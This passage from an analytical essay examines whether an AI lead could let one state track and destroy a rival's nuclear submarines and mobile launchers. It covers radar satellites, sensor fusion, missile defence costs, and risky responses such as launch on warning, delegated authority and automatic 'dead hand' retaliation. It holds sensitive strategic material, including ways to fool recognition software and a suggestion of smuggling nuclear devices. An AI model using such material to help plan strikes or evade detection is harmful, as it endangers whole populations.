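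The saving is smaller than the drop in price per satellite, because a small satellite has a weaker radar and a smaller antenna. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that it can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could. A hundred satellites at $5–10 million each cost $0.5–1 billion, so the same radar coverage costs between 50 and 100 percent of what it did in 2007, before adjusting for inflation. Mass production could increase the saving. The communication satellites that SpaceX builds by the thousand cost about $250,000 each, compared with about $50 million each for those in an earlier network. Nobody has shown that mass production can make powerful radars cheap too, but a planner in a lagging state could hardly assume that it won't.

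China and the United States are both expanding their military satellite networks. By 2024 China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years, as part of an effort to use space for surveillance and targeting, and the US Space Development Agency was building large constellations of small satellites. A satellite that tracks trucks carrying air-defence missiles can also track trucks carrying nuclear missiles. Fetter and Sankaran think that ordinary military needs drive both programmes, but that each could still make adversaries worry about their nuclear forces.

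Every country keeps its plans for hunting mobile missiles highly secret, according to Bracken, but the main purposes appear to differ. The United States wants to find missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere, whereas China mostly wants to track ships and aircraft. The United States has no mobile nuclear launchers on land, so a Chinese lead in this hunt would not expose the American deterrent, though it could expose India's or Russia's.

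### Lieber and Press and their critics

Lieber and Press make the best-known case that hiding is becoming harder. They point out that sensors have become more varied, record more kinds of signal, stay over their targets for longer and show finer detail. The first American spy satellites could detect objects about 8 metres across, while current ones can reportedly show details smaller than 10 centimetres. Modern satellites also transmit images almost immediately, whereas early ones dropped canisters of film for aircraft to catch, and the pictures could take weeks to reach an analyst.

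They also identify a weakness of concealment that bears directly on the fear of a future window of vulnerability. A hidden force can go from very safe to completely exposed almost overnight if a rival finds a way to locate it, and its owner may not find out. Reinforced silos become vulnerable gradually as missiles grow more accurate, so their owner can follow the trend.

Lieber and Press examine the threat to launchers through a hypothetical American-led attack on a small North Korean force, in which radar satellites and drones do much of the searching. The case illustrates well what a rich country can do to a small, poor one, but it is not a good guide to Russia, which has far more room to hide launchers and much stronger air defences.

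The physicist Alvin Saperstein and, separately, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had not shown a threat to submarine forces. That is reassuring for the United States but not for a country that relies on truck-mounted missiles. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT made the more relevant objection in a letter published alongside Saperstein's in 2018. They argued that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in searching without comparing them with improvements in hiding, such as electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons.

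Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but replied that countries with considerable resources would find it easier to protect their forces than poorer and less advanced ones. They also argued that launcher crews now have a much harder job, because they must time their movements around a growing number of radar satellites and deal with sensors on the ground. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns which states can keep up with better sensors. Carr and MacDonald were right that a list of sensor improvements cannot settle this. A list of possible countermeasures cannot settle it either, because a state's ability to hide its missiles depends on its terrain, its money and how well its crews follow their procedures.

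### A proving ground for military AI

Bracken focuses more on why the hunt will continue than on whether it would succeed against a major power. He calls it an "exemplar", a demonstration of what is feasible even if it works only on a small scale, like AI's victories at the board game Go. The mission has a clear goal and needs AI, drones, cloud computing and hacking to work together, so armed forces can use it to learn how to combine them. Bracken thinks the major powers are pursuing it both to destroy missiles that could harm them and to avoid falling behind their rivals in military AI.

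Because of the second motive, tracking could improve even if no government intended to disarm Russia or China. Commercial firms develop much of the underlying technology anyway. Bracken notes that satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, though with difficulty, but a picture of a data centre doesn't show what its software can do. A lagging state would therefore struggle to measure how far behind it was. He suggests that the doubling of China's nuclear forces predicted in a 2019 American forecast may reflect Chinese concern about AI-directed search.

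Bracken's argument is stronger on motives than on performance. Finding a few launchers in North Korea would show that the system works there, but not that it could follow about 200 launchers across Russia at once. Even so, a success there might strengthen the fears Russia already has.

### Decoys, disguises and false alarms

Recognition software has to be very accurate because launchers are rare. Suppose the search area contains one launcher for every million other vehicles. If the software mistakes one in 10,000 of those vehicles for a launcher, it reports about 100 false targets for each real one, the same error rate and ratio that Fetter and Sankaran use. The attacker can reduce the problem by following a launcher from its base, since the software then has to track one vehicle instead of picking it out from a million. But the software can lose the launcher in a tunnel, on a crowded motorway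 or during a gap between satellites, and the attacker then has to search for it again.

A US Air Force test shows how badly software can fail when conditions change. Engineers had trained a program to recognise a missile from images taken at a slant. When they tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported that it was right 90 per cent of the time. The test dates from 2021 or earlier, and recognition software has improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. But unfamiliar conditions remain a problem, because a state can keep its best decoys and jammers out of its peacetime exercises, leaving the attacker with no examples of them to train on.

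Disguise can be cheaper than building decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry from the outside and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. Radio deception is also cheap. A state could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one and use generative AI to produce convincing radio traffic for them.

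A defender can also exploit a weakness in neural networks, which can misclassify a picture after tiny, carefully chosen changes to it. Researchers have found that a change designed to fool one network often fools others, so a defender can build a substitute for the attacker's software and practise on that without seeing the original. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed protections against such tricks. Fetter and Sankaran acknowledge that every known trick also has some defence, so neither side can count on winning. Much of this research used digital images, and disguising a real truck from several sensors at once is harder. Still, fooling a classifier takes much less skill than building the best one, which is encouraging for a lagging state.

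The defender could also attack the satellites used to track its missiles. Russian and Chinese analysts have described plans to degrade America's ability to track mobile targets in a war. Attacking satellites is less effective against large constellations, because their owner can lose many satellites and quickly launch more. Jamming the satellites' radars may be more practical, particularly over the defender's own territory.

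Some of the technologies that help find mobile missiles also make them easier to hide. Satellites that communicate by laser are hard to jam, so dispersed launchers could still receive orders. Fetter and Sankaran expect navigation signals from small satellites in low orbit to be about a thousand times stronger than those of GPS. Crews that can always find their exact position depend less on launch sites surveyed in advance, which makes their movements less predictable. These benefits go to states that own such satellites or can rely on a friendly country's.

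Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable state should be able to counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that its leaders will think these measures are enough without also building more weapons. A decoy that works in a trial against the state's own sensors may not work against the rival's, and leaders have no safe way to find out.

### Launchers in their garrisons

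Lieber and Press write that most countries keep their mobile launchers in reinforced shelters in peacetime and plan to disperse some of them in a conflict. In their model, two of the smaller American submarine warheads aimed at each shelter would be expected to destroy every shelter, if the warheads had improved fuses. An attacker that achieves surprise hardly needs AI to find the launchers, because it already knows where the shelters are.

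Even commercial satellites can find missile bases. Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018) described one at Sakkanmol with deep tunnels for its weapons. CSIS (2025) documented another at Sinpung-dong, about 27 km from the Chinese border, which probably has six to nine intercontinental missiles with their launchers. It is one of about 15 to 20 undeclared North Korean missile facilities. Korea Daily's *New North Korea ICBM base discovered, nuclear threat to U.S. mainland* reported that public researchers had not previously confirmed the base in detail, although some of the evidence dates back to 2003. Intelligence agencies may have known about it much earlier.

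In a conflict, the launchers at Sinpung-dong would leave the base, meet special units that bring the warheads and then operate from sites surveyed in advance. China also appears to plan to move launchers from their garrisons to remote protected sites. An attacker who had identified these sites or could spot the launchers on their way might destroy the launchers before they were ready to fire. AI matters most during this move because software that monitors every garrison at once could detect unusual activity within minutes. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could tempt a government that already expects war to strike before the launchers get away.

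Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles and that doing so would be an extraordinary and dangerous step. AI trained on peacetime movements therefore has no examples of the event it is supposed to predict, and the crews have never carried out a dispersal on that scale.

States accept the risk of keeping launchers in garrison because they expect enough warning to disperse them. Their window of vulnerability would open once AI-enabled tracking meant dispersal no longer protected the launchers.

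### Which states are most exposed

Mobile launchers are probably easier to find than submarines at sea. A radar satellite can survey in minutes an area that an attack submarine would need weeks to search. Launchers are also more numerous, and each carries fewer warheads. Russia has about 70 warheads per missile submarine but only about three per mobile launcher, so losing track of a few launchers leaves fewer warheads unaccounted for than losing track of one submarine. Still, the launchers that an attacker missed could carry dozens of warheads.

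North Korea is in the weakest position. It has less than 1 per cent of Russia's land area, no missile submarines in service and an opponent with the world's most advanced sensors. American and South Korean aircraft can observe much of the country from outside its borders. Its main protections are its mountains, its tunnels and uncertainty about how many launchers it has. Pakistan has no missile submarines either, and it has to hide its launchers in a much smaller country than Russia. Bracken considers both states slow to recognise the danger. He adds that an attacker could threaten such small forces with drones, stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, without using nuclear weapons.

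China has more launchers and more space than either, and it can build good decoys and jammers. Its weakness is that it needs time to get warheads out of storage. Russia can hide its launchers in a larger territory and keeps more of its force ready. Both countries have good reason to worry about individual launchers, but much less reason to expect that a rival will soon be able to track nearly all of them at once.

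## Could an AI lead turn better tracking into a disarming strike?

Tracking a submarine or launcher is only one step towards destroying it, and a disarming first strike has to destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. Small failure rates add up quickly. If an attacker destroys each target with probability p, and there are n targets, its chance of destroying them all is

P = pⁿ

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would destroy all ten about 60 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would destroy them all about 37 per cent of the time. It would destroy both forces completely about 22 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100 launchers, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

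Each success rate also depends on several steps. Suppose the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of locating a launcher, a 98 per cent chance that its weapon works and a 98 per cent chance that the launcher neither moves away nor fires first. Its chance of destroying that launcher is then only 94 per cent.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, so an attacker who misses one submarine is no more likely to miss the next. This is roughly true if each miss has its own cause, such as a faulty warhead. It is false if the attacker relies on one new sensor that exposes either all the submarines or none. Suppose the sensor has a 95 per cent chance of exposing all ten and a 5 per cent chance of exposing none. The success rate per submarine is still 95 per cent, but the attacker now destroys the whole fleet 95 per cent of the time instead of 60. The other 5 per cent of the time, all ten submarines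 survive to retaliate.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a disarming strike must be. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A lagging state that takes this policy seriously may feel exposed long before anyone can disarm it completely.

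### The narrow route and the research route

AI could help an attacker in two different ways. In the narrower one, specialised models search sonar recordings and satellite images for submarines and launchers. Their performance depends mostly on sensors and data. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that too few images of mobile launchers exist to train a reliable detector, and that even the best AI cannot make up for missing data. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that armed forces don't use AI on its own, and that spies, drones and satellites can supply secret training data while analysts check what the software finds. He also argued that AI doesn't have to work every day, because an attacker can wait for a brief period when the attacker knows where all the targets are.

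The shortage of images is probably less serious than Loss and Johnson feared. Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing and that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine. But parade photos are poor training data for detecting launchers hidden under nets in forests.

A gap in general-purpose AI matters less for tracking. A state whose best general models are two years behind can still train a good sonar classifier on its own recordings. Even the best general models help little without sensors near the targets.

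On the research route, general AI does much of the work of engineers and programmers, which makes satellites, interceptors and underwater drones cheaper and quicker to develop. Falling behind in AI could matter most on this route, because the leading state could afford military systems that the lagging state could not match.

### Pimpale's case for the research route

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out the research route in detail. He is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and used to work on AI evaluations. He lists six things that an attacker must do:

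1. Prevent launch on warning. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes, before leaders had time to assess the attack and respond.
2. Find and destroy the missile submarines. Radar and lidar satellites would locate them, and underwater drones would follow them.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers, using the same radar satellites.
4. Destroy the silos with fast and very accurate missiles.
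5. Intercept the missiles that survive and are fired in retaliation.
6. Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. He measures this expense with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against missile defence. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the lagging state still pays $1 million per missile, the ratio becomes one to ten, and building more missiles no longer protects the lagging state.

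A longer essay by Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is set between 2032 and 2038, in a scenario where AI can do most routine office work and programming and either the United States or China is well ahead. Pimpale considers Russia only as a target, because it has no significant AI industry. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead could build a submarine-tracking system in two to four years, useful missile defences in three to five, and the whole capability in two to five. If a state gained such a lead in 2035, its rival's window of vulnerability would open between 2037 and 2040.

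The attack would be easiest as a surprise in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and the attacker has to find only the submarines at sea. But preparing it would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and a leak could prompt the victim to disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale calls this risk the biggest uncertainty about overcoming launch on warning. Otherwise, overcoming launch on warning depends less on AI than the rest of the plan does.

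### How much cheaper could AI make the hardware?

Pimpale's assumptions about software look reasonable. He expects AI to complete programming tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests can't reliably measure anything longer. That success rate is far too low for unsupervised weapons work, but the trend fits Pimpale's forecast.

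The evidence for hardware is weaker. Pimpale acknowledges that current models often make mistakes when reasoning about physical objects. He expects companies to fix this by commissioning better training data, since AI has improved at similar rates in many other fields. He also cites a 2021 study that put aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. Exposure measures how much of the work AI might affect, but not how much cheaper it would make a satellite.

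The accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, give a better idea of how far AI could cut costs. According to Pimpale, research and development takes 28–48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21–22 per cent. The remaining 31–51 per cent goes on producing and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research, sales and administration at no cost, the total would fall by a factor of two to three. For the tenfold reduction he thinks possible, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by between two thirds and four fifths.

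Some of those costs could fall too. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover the cost of design and testing from a few sales. But if a state ordered 100,000 star trackers, the design and testing cost per tracker would be small even without AI. Much of the saving would therefore come from mass production, which favours the state with the most factories. Pimpale thinks a longer AI race would favour China for this reason.

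Physical tests also limit how much AI can speed up a project. If design takes 80 per cent of the time and testing takes the rest, finishing the design instantly makes the project only five times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Pimpale expects new satellites to take at least a year or two, and new submarines five to seven years even if AI does nearly all the design. His greatest doubt is about moving from a prototype to mass production, because much of what factory workers know is not written down where an AI could learn it.

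Cheaper hardware helps most when the main obstacle is the number of machines required. For a network of underwater microphones, a tenfold fall in price helps as much as a 10 dB gain from software when sound spreads spherically. But cheaper hardware does not help a laser penetrate clouds. Sanchez finds that most new sensors fall far short of what a submarine search needs, partly because of such physical limits. Pimpale hopes AI research might find ways around some of them. His most speculative example is a compact detector for neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shielding can block. One existing detector contains about 50,000 tons of water, and he says nobody knows whether the quantum effect that might shrink it enough is physically possible.

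Pimpale's scenario requires the American lead over China to grow, either because AI speeds up its own development or because governments stop AI secrets from leaking. He puts the lead at about seven months. If it stays that short, China will have equally good AI for most of the two to five years that the United States needs to build the hardware. A large enough lead is easier to imagine over Russia, which he expects to rely on freely available models several years behind the best.

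### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence determines how many warheads a disarming strike can miss and still succeed. The current American system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and Pimpale gives each one a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time, if the failures are independent. But the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, and a single Russian submarine carries about 70. Even against 11, the chance of stopping them all is about 63 per cent.

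To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 70 warheads, the United States would need about nine interceptors for each, or 630 in total. At the current price of about $70 million each, they would cost $44 billion. Pimpale thinks AI and better management could reduce the price to about $3 million, so 630 would cost less than $2 billion. But each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he doesn't expect AI to make silos much cheaper. Storing several interceptors together would spread that cost.

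Decoys could undo much of the saving. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from it, the defence needs 6,300 interceptors instead of 630. Winter-Levy notes that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Machine learning could help tell decoys from warheads, but a rival can keep its best decoys hidden, as it can with mobile launchers, or distort what observers see in its missile tests. Pimpale proposes firing laser pulses at the objects, because a pulse should push a light decoy slightly off course but barely move a heavy warhead.

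Interceptors in orbit could avoid the problem by hitting a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But at any given moment, most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. Pimpale assumes that it takes about 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired together from one place. He estimates that 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, half for building them at $100,000 each and half for launching them at $100 per kg. At today's price of about $1,600 per kg, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. Building them at the 1988 production estimate for an earlier American design, adjusted for inflation, would add $88–147 billion.

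Even on Pimpale's optimistic figures, the cost-exchange ratio favours the lagging state when a submarine fires many missiles from one place. Each additional missile in the salvo requires another 10,000 interceptors, which together cost $2 billion. If the missile cost $100 million, the leading state would have to spend $20 for every dollar the lagging state spent. The ratio is better for the leading state against mobile launchers, because each carries one missile and the same 100,000 interceptors can cover launchers scattered over a wide area. Pimpale also suggests destroying a submarine from orbit after its first shot, since submarines can fire only about one missile a minute, but that requires another weapon, ready in the right place.

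Putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would also be a huge undertaking. At one tonne each, they would weigh 100,000 tonnes in total, so a rocket that carried 100 tonnes would have to fly almost every day for three years to launch them all.

The United States has revived the idea of interceptors in orbit with Golden Dome, a missile defence programme. When Pimpale wrote in 2026, the programme was still in development and the government had not published how many interceptors it planned. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for the missile defences under discussion, which is about 175 times Pimpale's estimate, although the two figures cover different things. Those defences might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's, so Golden Dome is far from being able to protect the United States from a large Russian attack. It is more relevant to North Korea,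 and to a future in which Russia or China fears that few of its missiles would survive a first strike.

### A plan that nobody can fully test

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even extremely advanced AI could make a disarming strike reliable. He makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He considers even AI far beyond human ability, but warns that discussion becomes pointless if people can attribute any power they like to it, so he looks for things that no AI could do.

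Complexity is one limit, because a disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, weapons, programs and people to work as intended. Replacing the people with machines would add more hardware and software that could fail. An AI would also lack some of the information it needs. If a commander chooses a launcher's route by flipping a coin in private, no AI could predict the route, however intelligent it was, because the information does not exist until the coin lands. The AI could still observe the launcher once it moved, so random routes hide a launcher's future positions better than its current one.

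Fearon also argues that nobody could test the whole plan. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it work every day, but a first strike happens once, against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. An AI could estimate the odds of success from simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the opponent's decoys, procedures and reactions, so leaders would have no good way to tell whether the estimate was accurate. Lalwani makes the same point by imagining advisers who tell the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this and whether to risk American cities on it.

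The attacker could test parts of the plan. A navy can follow a rival's submarines for years in peacetime and count how often it loses track of them, as the United States did in the Cold War. The attacker can also test its missiles and interceptors, but it can't rehearse doing everything at once against an opponent on alert. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that an attacker could be confident of success. It does not show that a strike would fail, and it offers limited reassurance to a lagging state, which can't test whether its forces would survive either and would have to rely on its rival's caution.

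Fearon thinks turning better AI into working equipment would still take time and thousands of decisions about factories, production and military organisation. He considers a near-perfect missile defence even less likely than a reliable first strike. Missiles that change course unpredictably would be very hard to stop, and a state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under any missile shield. Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes near major ports could stop it.

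Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion about submarines and launchers. Many of the countermeasures, such as decoys, nets and faster launchers, do not require the lagging state to match its rival's AI.

They are less certain about attacks on the computer networks that carry warnings and launch orders. AI-assisted hacking might delay retaliation long enough for an attacker to find more launchers. But the attacker could not safely test its software on the real networks, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of an attack. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed.

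### Is sensor fusion too hard for any computer?

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, results in theoretical computer science imply that no AI could solve the sensor fusion problem that a disarming strike involves. Fearon says Geist thinks the search for nuclear forces may be computationally intractable even with quantum computers, meaning that the work needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no practical computer could finish it.

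Fusion becomes difficult because each added sensor provides more evidence but also creates more combinations to check. Suppose two sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, but neither can tell which is which. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1, or about 3.6 million, ways to match one sensor's contacts with the other's. With a third sensor, there are about 13 trillion. Decoys, false alarms and missed vehicles increase the number further.

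A computer does not always have to check every combination. It can quickly find the best match between two sensors, and an approximate answer is often enough for larger problems. Proofs of intractability usually concern the hardest cases, and real tracking problems may be easier. For example, if ten launchers are hundreds of kilometres apart, most of the 13 trillion combinations are obviously wrong.

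But the side hiding its forces can try to make the problem harder by moving launchers close together, sending out decoys with them and having them separate under cover. An attacker relying on an approximate answer may then confuse a decoy with a launcher, and a disarming strike can tolerate very few such mistakes. Winter-Levy thinks the technical problem is very hard but doubts he would call it computationally impossible. His caution seems right, because Geist's argument gives a defender good reasons to invest in decoys but does not guarantee that a particular force will stay hidden.

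### How long a window would take to open, and who would notice

Winter-Levy compares how quickly the leading state turns better AI into a military advantage with how quickly the lagging state adapts. If the leading state is faster, it gains a window for a disarming strike. Such a window could be more likely if AI improved from below human level to far above it within months, and he and Lalwani say progress that fast might change their assessment. But armed forces would still have to test the new systems and change their plans and procedures, which usually takes much longer than the technical breakthrough.

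The table gives Pimpale's time estimates for the hardware, measured from when a state has a large enough AI lead. Neither he nor Winter-Levy gives a figure for the software.

| What the leading state builds | Time needed | What its rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Better software for data it already collects | Unknown, possibly very short | Almost nothing |
| New satellites | At least 1–2 years | The satellites, but not necessarily their purpose |
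| A full system for tracking submarines | 2–4 years | Satellites, and some of the underwater drones |
| Missile defences against a weakened retaliation | 3–5 years | Tests, launches and large numbers of interceptors |

The narrow route produces the least visible improvements. Winter-Levy warns that if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the signals and images it already collects, its rivals might not know. A fleet of underwater sensors or a missile shield would be much harder to hide, and rivals would have years to respond during construction. Pimpale also considers ways to hide hardware, such as adding a radar function to the thousands of Starlink communication satellites already in orbit, but doubts a state could keep this secret for long.

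Rivals may also react to equipment meant for another purpose. When the United States placed THAAD missile defences in South Korea, it had good reason to worry about North Korean missiles, but China protested strongly that the system might help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys. New radar satellites designed to watch tanks could cause similar alarm.

The length of the window depends on how quickly the lagging state can respond. Pimpale thinks it could cover launcher routes with metal mesh and deploy decoys within months, but new submarines would take at least five to seven years. If the leading state began building its submarine-tracking system in 2035 and the lagging state ordered quieter submarines the same year, the tracking system, if it worked, would be ready between 2037 and 2039. The first new submarines would arrive between 2040 and 2042 at the earliest. The old submarines would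 therefore be exposed for one to five years, unless decoys or new tactics protected them. If the improvement came from secret software instead, the lagging state might not know it needed to order new submarines.

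## What can a lagging state do short of attacking?

A lagging state that expects its missiles to become easier to find usually has years to respond, and hardly any of its options require advanced AI. If it can protect its forces cheaply and before they become vulnerable, it has no reason to consider war. But most measures that make a force harder to destroy take years, and several of the quicker ones work by making its weapons easier to fire. Decoys and covered roads for mobile launchers are the main measures that are quick and don't make the weapons easier to fire.

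The entries in the table are rough judgements, since governments keep most of the real costs secret.

| Measure | Cost | Time needed | Needs advanced AI? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More silos, launchers and warheads | Billions of dollars | Several years | No | Arms race |
| More existing submarines at sea | Extra crews and maintenance | Weeks to months | No | Rival may see preparations for war |
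| New submarines | Billions of dollars each | At least 5–7 years | No | Arms race |
| Protected patrol areas | Mines, sensors, ships and aircraft | Years | Useful but not essential | Clashes with intruding submarines |
| New means of delivery | High | More than ten years for Poseidon | No | Accidents, arms race |
| Launch on warning | Satellites and radars | Years to build the sensors, then only new orders and training | No | Launch on a false alarm |
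| Delegated launch authority | Very low | Days to weeks | No | Unauthorised launch |
| Automatic retaliation | Probably low | Months to years | No | Launch through a malfunction |

### More missiles and submarines

Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would work in the short term, because the attacker would have to expand its own forces before it could again be sure of destroying all of it. Silos suit this purpose because rivals already know where they are, so better tracking does not make them more vulnerable. China has shown that a state can build them quickly. In 2021, researchers including the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors nuclear arsenals, revealed three new Chinese silo fields with room for up to 320 missiles. Satellite images show the construction of one field between 2020 and 2023. Without the missiles, 320 silos would cost $6.7 billion if each cost $21 million, the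 price of an American interceptor silo.

China has probably loaded just over 100 of its 320 new silos, but an attacker aiming two warheads at every silo would need 640, or 80 per cent of the warheads the United States has for its land-based missiles. AI might help the attacker identify the empty silos by monitoring deliveries. Over time, an AI lead could also make it cheaper for the leading state to counter the lagging state's forces than for the lagging state to build them.

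A state can send more of its existing submarines to sea faster than it can build new ones. Suppose a state with six submarines keeps three on patrol instead of two, and an enemy knows where each one is 90 per cent of the time. If the enemy loses track of each submarine independently, the chance that it knows where all those on patrol are falls from 81 to 73 per cent. This small gain would put a lot of extra wear on the ships. China would also have to take more warheads out of storage and entrust them to crews at sea.

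Protected patrol areas for submarines, known as bastions, would probably help more, and a state needs most of the equipment for ordinary naval defence anyway. The main limits are geography and money. Russia and China already have bastions, but North Korea and Pakistan would have to build most of the defences as well as the submarines.

### Poseidon and other ways around missile defences

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, shows how slowly a new delivery system can arrive. According to Defence Matters, the weapon became public in 2015, and Russian state media reported in January 2023 that the first production torpedoes were complete. In October 2025, according to The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025), President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had launched a Poseidon from a submarine and run its reactor for the first time. A few days later,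 Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the second submarine expected to carry the torpedo, and Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025) still described the weapon as developmental.

Poseidon could avoid missile defences, but it would do little to counter better submarine tracking. Only two submarines carry it, and an attacker that could follow both might destroy every Poseidon before launch.

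In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon suggests that a state could get around a missile shield much more cheaply by smuggling small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. This needs no advanced AI and could be quicker than developing a missile. It would also be extremely dangerous, because thieves might take a device, and a government that discovered one in its own capital could easily conclude that an attack was under way.

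### Launch on warning

A state that already has warning satellites and missiles ready to fire can adopt launch on warning mainly by changing its orders and training. Suppose an alert reaches its leaders after four minutes, the upper end of the American estimate for China's system. The leaders and launch crews then have 26 minutes left if the attacking missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, but only six if the missiles come from a submarine near the coast and take ten minutes.

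Suppose, for illustration, that two convincing false alarms reach a country's leader over 20 years, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a launch. The total chance of an accidental nuclear attack is then about 4 per cent. If a tighter deadline raises the chance per alarm to 10 per cent, the total becomes 19 per cent. Hackers could add to the confusion. Pimpale thinks that they are unlikely to break into warning systems outright, but that AI could find flaws that let them delay warnings or make leaders doubt them.

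More reliable warning can also make leaders less hasty. The United States relies on a few large satellites in high orbits to warn of an attack. Fetter and Sankaran argue that many small satellites in low orbit would be much harder to disable. Some small satellites have already detected rocket exhaust with infrared cameras that need no special cooling. A government that trusted its satellites to survive could respond to a warning by dispersing its launchers instead of firing them. China could probably build such a network, but North Korea and Pakistan would struggle to afford one.

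### Goldstein and Salib on delegation and automatic retaliation

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what happens if one country wins the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner cannot dominate the world. It might win proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions, but it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state. If AGI threatens deterrence, the winner's rivals will take large risks to restore it. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the second outcome would be dangerous whoever won the race.

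They do not claim to know which outcome is more likely. Nuclear weapons use fairly simple technology, and countries disperse them and keep them off computer networks, so the weapons may resist even very capable AI. The networks that carry launch orders look more vulnerable.

One risky response they describe is delegating launch authority. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so assassinating the president could delay retaliation until the next person in line took over. If the government feared assassination by AI-guided drones, it could let other officials or commanders order a launch. This change would cost almost nothing, but each additional person with launch authority might use it in panic, by mistake or against the government's wishes. A safer step is to protect communications so that the leader's orders still get through. Fearon recommends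 keeping command networks strictly separate from all others.

Goldstein and Salib also expect that more states might build "dead hand" systems, which retaliate automatically. In one version, a computer launches the missiles unless it receives a coded message at regular intervals. A broken communication link, which usually prevents a launch in an ordinary command system, would cause one here. A power failure or software error could start a nuclear war unless the system also checked for explosions or asked a human to confirm. North Korea has already moved in this direction on paper, with a 2022 law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces.

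Their most extreme example is a weaker state that hides a nuclear stockpile at home and threatens to cause a nuclear winter by detonating it there. Missile defences could not stop this, because the bombs would not have to reach the rival. But most studies of nuclear winter attribute the cooling to soot from burning cities, and explosions in a remote place would produce far less. The state would also be threatening to poison its own territory. This threat is much less convincing than a dead hand connected to missiles.

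Goldstein and Salib, who describe their analysis as a starting point, show that frightened states would have dangerous options, but give little evidence about how often states would choose them over decoys or quieter submarines. Their argument is strongest on timing. They expect states to harden their arsenals once AGI seems about to threaten them, so the risk of an accidental launch could rise before a disarming strike became possible, and even if it never did. Launch on warning, delegated launch authority and automatic retaliation would then be ways to escalate without attacking.

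### What China and Russia have done

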